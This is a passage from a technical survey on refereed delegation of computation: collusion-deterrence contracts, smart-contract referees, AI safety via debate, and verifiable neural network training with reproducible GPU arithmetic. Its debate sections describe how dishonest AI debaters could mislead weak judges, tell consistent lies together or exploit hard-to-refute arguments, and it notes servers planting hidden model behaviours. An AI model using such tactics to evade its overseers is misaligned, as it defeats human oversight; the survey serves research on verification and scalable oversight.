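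In their "Colluder's contract", the leader, which proposes the fraud, pays the follower a bribe, and both put down a second deposit. A server that doesn't send the agreed false result forfeits this deposit to its partner. If the bribe in the illustration is 2 and the second deposit is 60, the leader earns 8 and the follower 12 when both cheat. If the follower betrays the leader, it earns $19 - 60 = -41$. Cheating is now the best choice for both. A similar contract with a forfeit of more than 4 would defeat the Minimal Refereed Mechanism, where betrayal earns only 4 more than collusion.

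The customer could offer a larger reward for betrayal, but the servers could respond by raising their deposits, and so on without end. Dong and colleagues avoid this with a "Traitor's contract", which lets a server report the fraud while appearing to take part in it:

1. The leader signs the Colluder's contract and pays in its money.
2. Before signing, the follower tells the customer and signs the Traitor's contract. It deposits 25, the third party's fee, and the customer deposits 65.
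3. The follower signs the Colluder's contract and sends the false result as agreed. It also sends the true result under the Traitor's contract.
4. The customer calls in the third party, which finds that both servers sent a false result. Both lose their original deposits of 40.
5. The follower gets its 25 back and receives the customer's 65.

The follower kept its promise to the leader, so it keeps the bribe and its second deposit. It earns $65 - 40 - 6 + 2 = 21$, more than the 12 it would have earned by staying silent, while the leader loses 42. The customer takes 80 from the two deposits and pays out 90, so the true result costs it only 10. A server that makes a false accusation loses 25, so the follower has to wait for the leader to sign before reporting. Otherwise the leader could back out and work honestly, and the report would be false.

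No rational server proposes the fraud, since its partner could betray it. Dong and colleagues prove that when all three contracts are available, the only sequential equilibrium is for both servers to compute honestly. They also ran the contracts on Ethereum, where each cost less than a dollar in fees.

The argument holds only if the servers have separate interests. If one company secretly owns both, it cares only about their combined payoff. It earns 20 if both servers cheat and 8 if both are honest, and it loses 21 if one reports the other, so it will cheat and never report. The proof also leaves out outside payments, such as a bribe from the customer's competitor. Dong and colleagues suggest larger deposits in that case, but the customer would need to know how much the competitor might pay.

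The contracts are also weaker when the same servers work together repeatedly. *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification* (Wang, Ren and Song) points out that the profits from collusion add up over many tasks and the servers learn to trust each other. In the example, a follower gains 9 by reporting the leader but gives up 8 on every later task they could have cheated on together. If it expects at least two more such tasks, it gains more by staying silent. The paper proposes adding reputation certificates, so that a server has more to lose than the deposit for one task.

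### A smart contract as referee

A smart contract can also act as the referee, comparing the results and conducting the search. The contract already holds the customer's money, which protects the servers from a customer who would refuse to pay. But anyone can read what the servers send to the contract.

Nabi describes a "copy attack" that exploits this, in which one server posts its result and the other posts the same result without running the program. If the first server was honest, the customer's only loss is the payment for a second computation that never took place. If the first server lied, the results still match, so the contract accepts the wrong result and pays both servers. The second server has a reason to copy even if it isn't malicious or in contact with the first, because copying earns it 10 and computing earns it 4.

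To guard against copying, Nabi has each server also send the Merkle root of its trace. If the results match, the contract requires each server to open a different leaf. With eight configurations, the first server might have to open leaf 1 and the second leaf 3. If the second server copied the result and the root, it doesn't have the hashes it needs to open leaf 3. But the contract must also stop the second server from reading the first server's reply before sending its own. That reply contains the hash of leaves 3 and 4 together and the hash of leaves 5 to 8, so a copier that saw it would only need to compute the first four configurations instead of all eight.

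Another defence is to hide the results until both servers have answered. Each server could first post a hash of its result, its name and a long random number, and reveal all three only after the other server has posted its hash. *Delegate* (Biçer and Küpçü, April 2026) presents a commitment-based protocol that prevents copying instead of just making it unprofitable. It works with more than two servers and remains secure even if some of them form a coalition. According to the paper, earlier schemes either handled only two servers or lacked a proof of security against coalitions that cooperate fully.

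*Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*, published in 2024, adapts the protocols of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum to a public referee and includes a test version on Ethereum. Its security proofs compare the real protocol with an imaginary one in which a trusted party returns the result. The real protocol is secure if an attacker can do nothing against it that they couldn't also do against the imaginary one, even while other protocols are running. The last condition matters on a blockchain because an attacker can take a message from one contract and use it in another.

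The proofs don't make the data private. *Secure Smart Contract-based Computation* (Avizheh, 2024) treats a smart contract as a referee that follows its rules but can't keep data secret, so protecting the servers' inputs and messages takes extra work. Dong and colleagues put only commitments to the input and the results on the blockchain. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to establish whether two hidden results are equal. Data is harder to hide in a dispute over a trace, because the contract has to read the data in the disputed step.

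Optimistic rollups and other blockchain systems have adopted the same dispute game, with the blockchain as referee. Since they have no fixed set of servers, they usually let anyone challenge a result before a deadline, often a week, so a dispute can involve many challengers. They usually also require deposits and fine participants who support a false result. Nehab and Teixeira object that some systems admit only a small committee of challengers, while others require deposits that grow with the amount of money at stake, which excludes people with less money. In their own tournament, the honest side's effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of opponents, while its reward could grow in proportion to that number if each opponent had to pay a deposit.

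## Debate between AI systems as a refereed dispute, 2018 to 2024

In every protocol so far, the referee can make the last check itself, by executing one instruction or evaluating a polynomial at one point. Many tasks people give AI systems have no such check. Whether a study has a serious flaw or a contract clause is ambiguous depends on a careful person's judgment, and people have time to answer only a few such questions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a weaker judge, usually a person. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the judge checks a single step of a long argument.

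### The debate game

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly. Developers often ask people to compare a model's answers and reward the model for the ones they prefer. This goes wrong if an answer has a flaw that the person doesn't notice. In a debate, a second AI system earns a reward for pointing the flaw out:

1. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
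2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the debate and decides which debater said the most useful true thing.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Debater A answers Alaska and debater B answers Bali. A objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, but if both debaters are strong, it is also evidence about the lines they didn't pursue, because a debater with a better objection would have raised it.

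The debaters are usually copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as the program AlphaZero learned Go. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say this has to be tested for each kind of task.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it identified 88.9 percent if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4 percent if the liar won whenever the judge picked any wrong digit. With four pixels chosen by the debaters, the figures were 85.2 and 59.7 percent. As in refereed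 delegation, a liar does better if it can change its story during the dispute.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

For their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power, to see how much a judge could supervise if the debaters' ability were no obstacle. Such a judge can decide every question in PSPACE, as in the public refereed games of the 1980s.

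One example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 0 to 15, but suppose A claims seven. A must then say how many are in each half of the range, and B points to a half where the count is wrong.

| Range | A's claim | A's claims for the two halves | B points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
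| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, so A loses. The same method works for a long simulation. A states the result and the state halfway through, B chooses the half that contains an error, and they repeat this until one step is left. This is almost the same as the 2011 bisection, except that only A reports states, and B, rather than the referee, chooses where to look.

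For numbers of up to 100 bits, the judge needs only 100 rounds and one primality test. The debaters must know the true counts, which takes far more computation. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps for numbers of up to $n$ bits, or about $10^{15}$ steps for 100 bits and $10^{30}$ for 200. No computer could carry out the 200-bit calculation.

A winning strategy that needs $10^{30}$ steps is no use for training a real model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in the conference version of their paper that assuming debaters have unlimited computing power would even allow protocols in which an honest debater could win only by searching through every possible solution. If both debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one might also benefit, because it could make an argument whose flaw is too hard for its opponent to find.

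The 2018 analysis also left the problem of randomness unsolved. Suppose a simulation includes 100 coin tosses and A claims that all came up heads. B can't call any single toss impossible, even though the whole sequence has a probability of one in $10^{30}$. Fixing a random seed in advance would make the simulation deterministic, as in refereed delegation, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real models could learn to play the resulting game. They also assumed a judge that never makes mistakes.

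### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues aimed to limit the honest debater's work. They model a task as a program that can consult an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The program represents instructions in ordinary language, and the oracle represents human judgement. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, exclude those with clear flaws and combine the rest statistically. The program consults the oracle to determine whether a study has a clear flaw.

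The judge consults the oracle by asking real people, while a debater uses what it learned in training to predict what a person would say, and may lie about its prediction. Training therefore requires only as many human answers as the judge requests, however many predictions the debaters make. After training, the developers still run the debate but no longer ask people, and they trust A's answer unless B objects.

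Single-server proofs built on sum-check don't work for tasks that depend on human judgment. Sum-check represents the computation with polynomials, and the referee gives a variable that originally stood for a bit a value such as 5. A person can say whether a study is flawed, but can't answer a question whose first bit is 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false when the computation can consult an arbitrary black box. A debate between two competing systems can work without the polynomials.

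In their definition, A argues that the answer is yes and B that it is no. If the answer is yes, an honest A must make the judge accept with probability at least $c$, whatever B does. If the answer is no, an honest B must keep the probability of acceptance to at most $s$, whatever A does. The definition requires $s < 1/2 < c$. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, but the honest one must win in polynomial time. The debate is "doubly efficient" if the judge also does far less work than the task takes.

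### Writing out the computation and pointing to an error

If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps:

1. A writes out the whole computation as a transcript, including every answer it attributes to the oracle.
2. B names one entry that it says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which that one depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the disputed one. If it is an oracle answer, the judge asks a person. If the entry is right A wins, and otherwise B wins.

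Suppose that a small review covers six studies, and the instructions are to answer yes if more than half of them have no clear flaw. A writes:

| Study | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | sound | flawed | sound | sound | sound | flawed |
| Sound so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A concludes that the answer is yes. B objects to A's judgement of study 5. The judge has a person read that study, the person finds a clear flaw, and B wins. If A had called study 5 flawed but still raised the count from 3 to 4, B would have objected to the addition, and nobody would have had to read a study. With 10,000 studies instead of six, the judge would still need at most one human judgement.

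If A's final answer is false, its transcript must contain an error. An honest B carries out the instructions itself and points to the first entry where A's transcript differs from its own. All earlier entries are correct, so this one doesn't follow from them, and the judge will see that. If A's transcript is correct, every entry passes the check, so even a B with unlimited computing power can't point to one that fails. The honest debater therefore always wins, so $c = 1$ and $s = 0$.

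The judge also has to know which entries a step depends on, since a dishonest B could otherwise make a correct step look wrong by pairing it with an outdated value. If the instructions fix the order in which the program reads its earlier entries, the judge can identify those entries from the step number alone.

The debate can also start from a solution that A proposes. A might write its own plan for the caffeine review, argue that each part is right, and then carry it out. The protocol stays the same, as long as a person with enough time could check the whole argument.

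The main limit of the method is that A has to write its argument in steps small enough for people to judge, even if another AI system would accept a much shorter version. Brown-Cohen and Irving warn in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that the version for people can be too long for any AI system to produce.

### Why the transcript needs no Merkle tree

In refereed delegation, a Merkle root stops a server from changing its earlier claims and lets the referee check a few words of memory without reading the rest. A visible transcript serves both purposes without cryptography, as long as A can't edit it once the dispute begins. The judge can look up the entries it needs. The result doesn't depend on a hash function, so it also holds against a debater that could find collisions.

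B's objection replaces bisection. The 2011 referee needs 40 queries to find the disputed step in a program of a trillion steps because the servers don't see each other's traces. B can read A's entire transcript and compare it with its own, so it finds the step without queries and sends the judge a 40-bit step number.

However, the full transcript has to be available. Brown-Cohen and colleagues record only the bit the machine writes in each step instead of its whole configuration, but for a trillion steps this still comes to 137 gigabytes. With Merkle trees, the referee received about 6 kilobytes during the whole dispute. If A kept the transcript on its own computer and sent the judge only the disputed part, the judge would again need a hash to check that A hadn't changed the transcript.

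Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another protocol for debates in which the judge reads every message. In each round, A states the configuration at the midpoint of the disputed steps, B says which half contains the error, and the judge reads the full configuration. For the trillion-step program with 268 megabytes of memory, the judge would read almost 11 gigabytes over 40 rounds, so Merkle trees would greatly reduce the reading.

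Cross-examination is another way to keep a debater consistent. The judge or the opponent puts a question to a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the earlier questions. The copy can't adjust its answer to what another copy has said, so a liar needs a complete false story that every copy would tell in the same way. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the idea in an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019. The copies must be unable to communicate, like the provers in the multi-prover proofs of the 1980s. This is easier to arrange in debate than with rented servers, because the developer runs both debaters and can delete earlier messages from a model's input.

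### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider a random oracle, where asking a question means picking a person at random and recording a yes or a no. The instructions then lead to "yes" with some probability, and the debaters argue whether it is at least $2/3$ or at most $1/3$. They build the transcript together, one entry at a time:

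1. A states the probability $p$ that the next entry is a yes, given the earlier entries.
2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more.
3. If the result is at most $p$, the entry is a yes. Otherwise it is a no.
4. B can stop the debate at this point and object to $p$. The judge then puts the question to many people. If the share who say yes is close enough to $p$, A wins, and otherwise B wins.
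5. If B never objects, the last entry decides the debate.

For example, A may say that a person would call a certain study flawed with probability 0.75. If the debaters choose the numbers 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.3, and the transcript records the study as flawed. As long as one debater chooses its number at random, the result is random, whatever the other does. A can therefore no longer pick the lucky outcomes the way it could in the simulation with 100 coin tosses.

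A could still misstate every probability by an amount too small for B to prove. How much this matters depends on the task, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it with a number $K$. If every probability is off by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer can change by at most about $K\delta$.

Suppose the instructions are to ask 1,000 people a question to which all of them would say no, but A gives each a 0.1 percent chance of saying yes. If the final answer is one randomly chosen person's answer, the chance of a yes rises only from 0 to 0.1 percent, so $K$ is about 1. If the final answer is instead yes whenever an odd number of people said yes, the chance rises from 0 to 43.2 percent, so $K$ is at least 432.

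The theorems give these costs for a task of $T$ steps that uses $S$ units of memory and asks the oracle questions of length $l$:

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judgements, halving | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Fixed judgements, transcript | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Random judgements | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2 + l\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

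With random judgements, the honest debater wins with probability at least $3/5$, so a dishonest A wins with probability at most $2/5$. Most of that bound is the chance, up to $1/3$, that the instructions themselves lead to a wrong yes. Undetected errors in the probabilities add at most $1/150$, and the remaining 6 percentage points cover bad luck when B and the judge estimate probabilities from samples. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result reduces the chance of error from 40 percent to about 2 percent.

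The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task if $K$ stays the same, but it can be very large. If B objects, the judge in the proof collects $192 \cdot (150K)^2 \cdot \ln 100$ answers, which is about 20 million for $K = 1$. A tighter analysis would probably reduce this number, but the protocol as written is far from practical. For the question about an odd number of people, even $K^2$ is more than 186,000, so asking all 1,000 people would be far less work. In general, the protocol saves human judgements only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

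### Servers and debaters compared

Debate and refereed delegation correspond closely in structure, but they make different assumptions about the parties.

| Refereed delegation | Debate | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Debater | Each can do the whole task, and nobody has to trust it. | A server runs an exact program, while a debater predicts human answers and can be wrong without lying. |
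| Referee | Judge | Neither can do the whole task, and each checks one disputed step. | A referee's program always gives the same ruling, but people make mistakes and disagree. |
| Committed trace | Written transcript | Both fix the claims before anyone checks a step. | A hash keeps the trace short and needs no reader, but the opponent must read the whole transcript. |
| One machine step | One human judgement | One false step is enough to lose. | Anyone can recompute an instruction, but a judgement has no result apart from what people answer. |
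| One honest server | One honest debater | The honest side wins, whichever side it is on. | Delegation assumes that one server is honest, while debate relies on training to make a model honest. |

A referee can show that a machine step is wrong, but a judge only learns what people think of a step. The theorem for random judgements allows people to disagree, but it treats their average answer as the truth. If most people make the same mistake about a kind of study, a debater who is honest by the definition has to predict that mistake and argue for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong on some questions, and whether debaters can manage with less accurate predictions of human answers.

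Two companies' servers may fail independently, but two copies of one model probably miss the same errors. If A makes a mistake that B would also make, B doesn't object and A's answer stands, just as a referee accepts a wrong result that both servers return. Using different models would reduce this risk, but one might be much stronger than the other. Irving and colleagues want debaters of about equal strength, because a much stronger liar might make claims that its opponent can't refute.

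Like the deposits in the previous section, the reward in a debate is meant to give participants a reason to be honest. Since one debater gains exactly what the other loses, the two can't increase their combined reward by agreeing on a lie. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea, because nobody can define honesty in advance and debaters rewarded this way could tell consistent lies together. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) still doubt that developers can count on having one truthful debater and two equally capable models. They give single-prover proofs for tasks whose result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong.

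### The evidence on descent

The papers don't support the idea that debate grew out of refereed delegation, despite the similarities. *AI safety via debate* cites no work on refereed delegation or refereed games, and relies on a theory of computation textbook for its main theorem. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate "while trying to better understand amplification", a training method in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described debate and amplification as closely related in a 2021 interview on AXRP. Barnes and colleagues trace cross-examination to a conversation with Chelsea Voss, not to multi-prover proofs.

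The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate draws on research into delegation to a single server. It takes the idea of double efficiency from Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, and it cites Feige and Kilian's game between two competing players. The one-round delegation protocol of 2011 also builds on these two works, so research on debate and research on refereed delegation share sources. Even so, neither paper on debate credits refereed delegation. The 2023 paper does not cite Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, and the related-work section of the 2024 version doesn't mention them either.

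Two later papers on debate do cite the 2013 journal article by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, each in one sentence about related work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the article as a study of "a similar model with competing provers". That paper was first posted in June 2025, and the citation is in the July 2026 version. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions the article as work on secure delegation. Neither paper attributes any part of its own protocol to the article.

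In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) extend refereed delegation to comparing machine learning models. They cite the 2018 debate paper as related work but describe its methods and goals as "very different" from theirs. In one of their main tools, however, one prover states the sum over a range and the sums over its two halves, and the other prover points to a half whose sum is false. The provers repeat this on the chosen half until the verifier can check a single value, as in the debate about prime numbers.

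Such parallels most likely arose because both groups used an old technique. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that many classical proofs about PSPACE split a computation at its midpoint and examine one half. Anyone who knows those proofs and wants a weak judge to check a long computation could arrive at bisection without reading about delegation. A missing citation doesn't prove that the debate researchers didn't know the earlier work, but the documented influence of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on debate consists of two sentences written after the main protocols existed.

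## Disputes over neural network training and inference, 2021 to 2026

Training a neural network follows an exact program, unlike the tasks in a debate, where the judge has to consult people because no such program exists. Customers often rent the machines that run the training. A dishonest server could stop early and return a half-trained model, or add its own data to give the model a hidden behaviour. Refereed delegation can expose both kinds of fraud, but the 2011 protocol needs several changes first.

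A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly matrix multiplications, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training step runs the network on a batch of examples (the forward pass), works back through the same operations to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and then adjusts the parameters using a rule called the optimizer. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Inference means using the trained network.

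### Why the 2011 protocol does not fit

The configurations are very large. Llama-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, takes up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter, and Adam's averages take up another 64. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash all of this once.

It is also unclear what should count as a step. Quin's referee executes a single processor instruction, but a graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of instructions at once. If a whole training step counts as one step, the referee must receive 96 gigabytes and run the forward and backward passes itself.

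The hardest problem is that two honest servers may get different results. Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, and they round after every operation. The order of the operations can therefore change the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers in a 16-bit format:

$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 1, \qquad 65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 0.$$

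The format has no number between −65504 and −65472, so −65503 rounds to −65504 and the 1 disappears.

A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and each GPU design splits it differently. Badash and colleagues had two Nvidia GPUs multiply the same pairs of numbers and add up the products. The L40S returned 0 and the A100 returned 0.0020. If two honest servers used these chips, their hashes would differ, and the referee would rule against at least one of them.

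Agatha, a smart contract for neural network inference that Zheng and colleagues described in 2021, avoids the problem by changing the arithmetic. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, Agatha puts the network's operations in an agreed order, so that the search can find the disputed one, and uses fixed-point numbers. These are whole multiples of a small unit, such as a thousandth, so their sum is the same in any order. However, they cover a narrow range. In thousandths, an adjustment of 0.0004 becomes zero, and a network that needs many such adjustments would stop learning. Gensyn, which developed Verde, concludes that the method does not extend to training.

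### Verde: first the training step, then the operation

Arun and colleagues published Verde in February 2025. It keeps floating-point arithmetic and searches twice, first for a disputed training step and then for a disputed operation within it. With two servers, it works as follows:

1. The customer specifies the network as a graph of operations in a fixed order, along with the initial parameters, the training data and settings such as the optimizer and the batch size.
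2. Both servers train the network and save checkpoints at agreed steps. Each sends the referee a hash of its final state. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
3. If they differ, each server sends the hashes of all its checkpoints at once. The referee finds the first checkpoint where they differ, and the servers rerun the interval before it with more closely spaced checkpoints.
4. They repeat this until the interval is a single training step. The servers agree on the state before the step and disagree on the state after it.
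5. Each server reruns this step and sends one hash for each operation. The referee finds the first operation for which the hashes differ.
6. Both servers open their records of that operation, and the referee decides which record is right.

Plain bisection would use a separate round for each checkpoint requested. Arun and colleagues have all the checkpoint hashes sent together because sending fewer than a hundred short hashes adds less overhead than the extra rounds would.

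If a training run has 8,000 steps and the servers use 20 checkpoints at each level, they rerun 400 steps after the first comparison, then 20, then 1. The total is 421 steps, or 5.3 percent of the run. With 100 checkpoints, they rerun 80 steps and then 1, or 1.0 percent. By the checkpoint formula given earlier, the share stays under 6 percent with 20 checkpoints and under 1.1 percent with 100, however long the run is.

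For Llama-8B, hashing 20 checkpoints takes about five minutes, while hashing the state after each of the 8,000 steps would take 33 hours. Storage is a bigger burden. The estimate of a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints counts only the parameters. To resume training from a checkpoint, a server also needs the optimizer's averages, which triple the total to about 1.9 terabytes.

### One Merkle tree for both searches

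A dishonest server might send a false hash for the state after the disputed step, then truthfully describe the step's operations when the referee asks. The referee would find no operation on which the servers disagree. Verde prevents this by building the checkpoint hash from the records of the operations.

Each record names the operation, its settings and the operations it is connected to, and contains a hash of every input and output tensor (array of numbers). The hashes of all the records for one training step form the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the root is the checkpoint hash. Since the records include hashes of the updated parameters, the root commits the server to both the new state and the operations that produced it. When a server later sends its list of operation hashes, the referee rebuilds the tree and checks that the root matches the one it received during the first search.

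A network with a single parameter can show how the referee decides. The parameter is 2, and the network predicts an output by multiplying it by the input. The training example has input 3 and target 7. An honest server records these operations:

| Operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict: multiply | parameter 2, example 3 | 6 |
| 2. Find the error: subtract | prediction 6, target 7 | −1 |
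| 3. Find the gradient: multiply | error −1, example 3 | −3 |
| 4. Update: subtract a tenth of the gradient | parameter 2, gradient −3 | 2.3 |

The dishonest server's record can differ in three ways:

- **Graph structure.** The server adds in operation 1 instead of multiplying. The referee compares the record with the customer's graph and doesn't have to calculate anything.
- **Input.** The server uses 5 as the parameter in operation 1. The parameter comes from the previous checkpoint, whose root both servers accept, so the referee asks for a Merkle proof that the input belongs to that checkpoint. Only the server that used 2 can give one. If the server instead uses −4 as the error in operation 3, the referee opens the record of operation 2, where both servers reported −1.
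- **Output.** The server uses the right inputs in operation 3 but reports −2. The referee gets the inputs, multiplies −1 by 3, and rules for the server that reported −3.

The referee therefore calculates only if the outputs differ, and then it executes a single operation. That operation can be a large matrix multiplication. Arun and colleagues point out that the largest multiplication in most language models can be split into multiplications of a matrix by a single column, each of which needs a few dozen megabytes of memory. They estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. If that is still too much, the servers can divide the operation into smaller ones and search again.

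### RepOps: adding in a fixed order

Verde works only if all honest servers produce the same bits. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of neural network operations that give identical results on different chips. They took the approach from Microsoft's *RepDL* (2025), which rounds every result correctly and keeps the order of operations fixed.

RepOps adds up the terms of each entry in a matrix product one after another, in a fixed order, but it lets the GPU compute different entries at the same time and in any order. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, for example, produces a million entries, each a separate sum of 1,000 terms. Large matrices have enough entries to keep the GPU busy, but small ones leave many of its processors idle.

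The measurements fit this explanation. For large matrices, multiplication took 60 to 70 percent longer than with Nvidia's own software on an RTX 3090 GPU, and about 35 percent longer on a T4. For matrices of size 256, it took around 200 percent longer. For whole models, RepOps added this much time:

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
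| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Arun and colleagues attribute Llama-1B's poor results on the T4 to that GPU's small, slow memory. DistilBERT does badly partly because it uses several operations that they had not optimised.

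An overhead of 374 percent means that training takes 4.7 times as long. Since refereed delegation needs two servers, training Llama-1B takes 9.5 times the computing time of one ordinary run on T4s and 3.3 times on A100s.

This version of RepOps ran on only one GPU at a time, while large models need many. It also supported only 32-bit numbers, because chips follow the floating-point standard less consistently at 16 bits. Most developers train at lower precision to save time and memory. The table compares 32-bit RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training, so it understates the overhead for a customer who normally uses 16 bits.

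### From one GPU to 48

Gensyn has since removed both limits. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) won the best poster award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May. In September, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, described a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that they trained with RepOps on 48 H100 GPUs. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on a single device, including an ordinary PC or an Apple computer, and compare the result with the published hash.

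Chips differ in more than the order of additions. Some chips compute $a \times b + c$ in one operation and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. RepOps always rounds twice. Apple GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip. Each maker also has its own random number generator. RepOps instead calculates every random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every chip gets the same number.

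The training data must also arrive in the same order however many GPUs share the work. Donaghy and colleagues define a single sequence of training texts before dividing it among the GPUs. They also fix the order in which the GPUs add up their gradients, so that one device can repeat the same additions one after another.

All this makes training much slower. On eight GPUs, the reproducible 16-bit version took about 12 times as long as ordinary optimised software. Donaghy and colleagues therefore trained with 8-bit numbers, which reduced the slowdown to a factor of 6.8. On 48 GPUs the slowdown fell to 5.2, because ordinary training lost more time to the slow network between machines. These figures exclude hashing, which took about six seconds of each 28-second step. Including it raises the 48-GPU slowdown to 6.7.

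The full run took almost 28 days on 48 GPUs, or more than three and a half years of GPU time. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors each replay a few steps, so no rival server has to repeat the whole run. However, a false step goes unnoticed unless an honest auditor happens to replay it.

RepOps also covers inference, as part of Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE). According to the documentation, results from earlier versions may not be reproducible with the current one, so a customer has to specify the version along with the program. Parts of the software are proprietary, and if all the servers have to run the same closed library, they will also share its bugs.

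### Letting the chips round differently

Other researchers let servers use ordinary software and deal with the differences afterwards. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the server compute each operation with extra digits, round the result, and log its rounding decisions. Rounding usually removes differences between chips, but a value close to a rounding boundary can go either way. For example, if the server's chip gets 0.12499 and an auditor's gets 0.12501, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13. The server records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too when repeating the training. If the final models still differ, a binary search finds the step where the two runs diverged.

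According to Arun and colleagues, training GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with this method, which is less than the overhead of RepOps. But the log takes 18 megabytes per training step, or 1.4 terabytes for 80,000 steps. The method also needs a number format with more digits than the one used for training, which limits it when training already uses high precision. It assumes that the differences between chips always stay within these extra digits, which nobody has proved.

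*Hawkeye*, which Srivastava and Boneh also worked on, instead imitates the GPU. Badash and colleagues gave Nvidia's matrix hardware specially chosen numbers to find out how it rounds and adds. To find the order in which it adds terms, they combined very large terms that cancel one another with very small ones. If the GPU adds the large terms together first, the small ones remain in the result, but otherwise rounding can erase them. With this information, they reproduced matrix multiplications from three generations of GPU bit for bit on an ordinary processor, in 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

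This would suit a referee, because it has to recompute only one operation and the servers can keep their fast software. The referee only needs to know which GPU they used. But the servers would have to use GPUs that calculate the same way and software that divides up the work identically, or honest servers would disagree.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows small differences between results. A server runs the model and posts its result, and anyone whose own result differs by more than an agreed tolerance can challenge it. The server then divides the disputed part of the network into smaller parts, and the challenger picks the first one whose output is too far off. They repeat this with the chosen part until one operation is left.

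Each operation has two tolerances. One is the largest error that rounding could cause in theory, which the referee can calculate by itself. The other comes from measurements on several kinds of GPU and is 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. Yao and colleagues tested how much a dishonest server could change a result while staying within the tolerances. Up to 2.4 percent of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded under the theoretical tolerances, and none succeeded under the measured ones. In normal operation, the system added 0.3 percent to the model's response time.

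A committee votes on whether the last operation is within the tighter tolerance, and most of the committee must be honest. Refereed delegation was meant to require only one honest server. With the theoretical limits, the referee can still decide alone, but a dishonest server can deviate further from the correct result without being caught.

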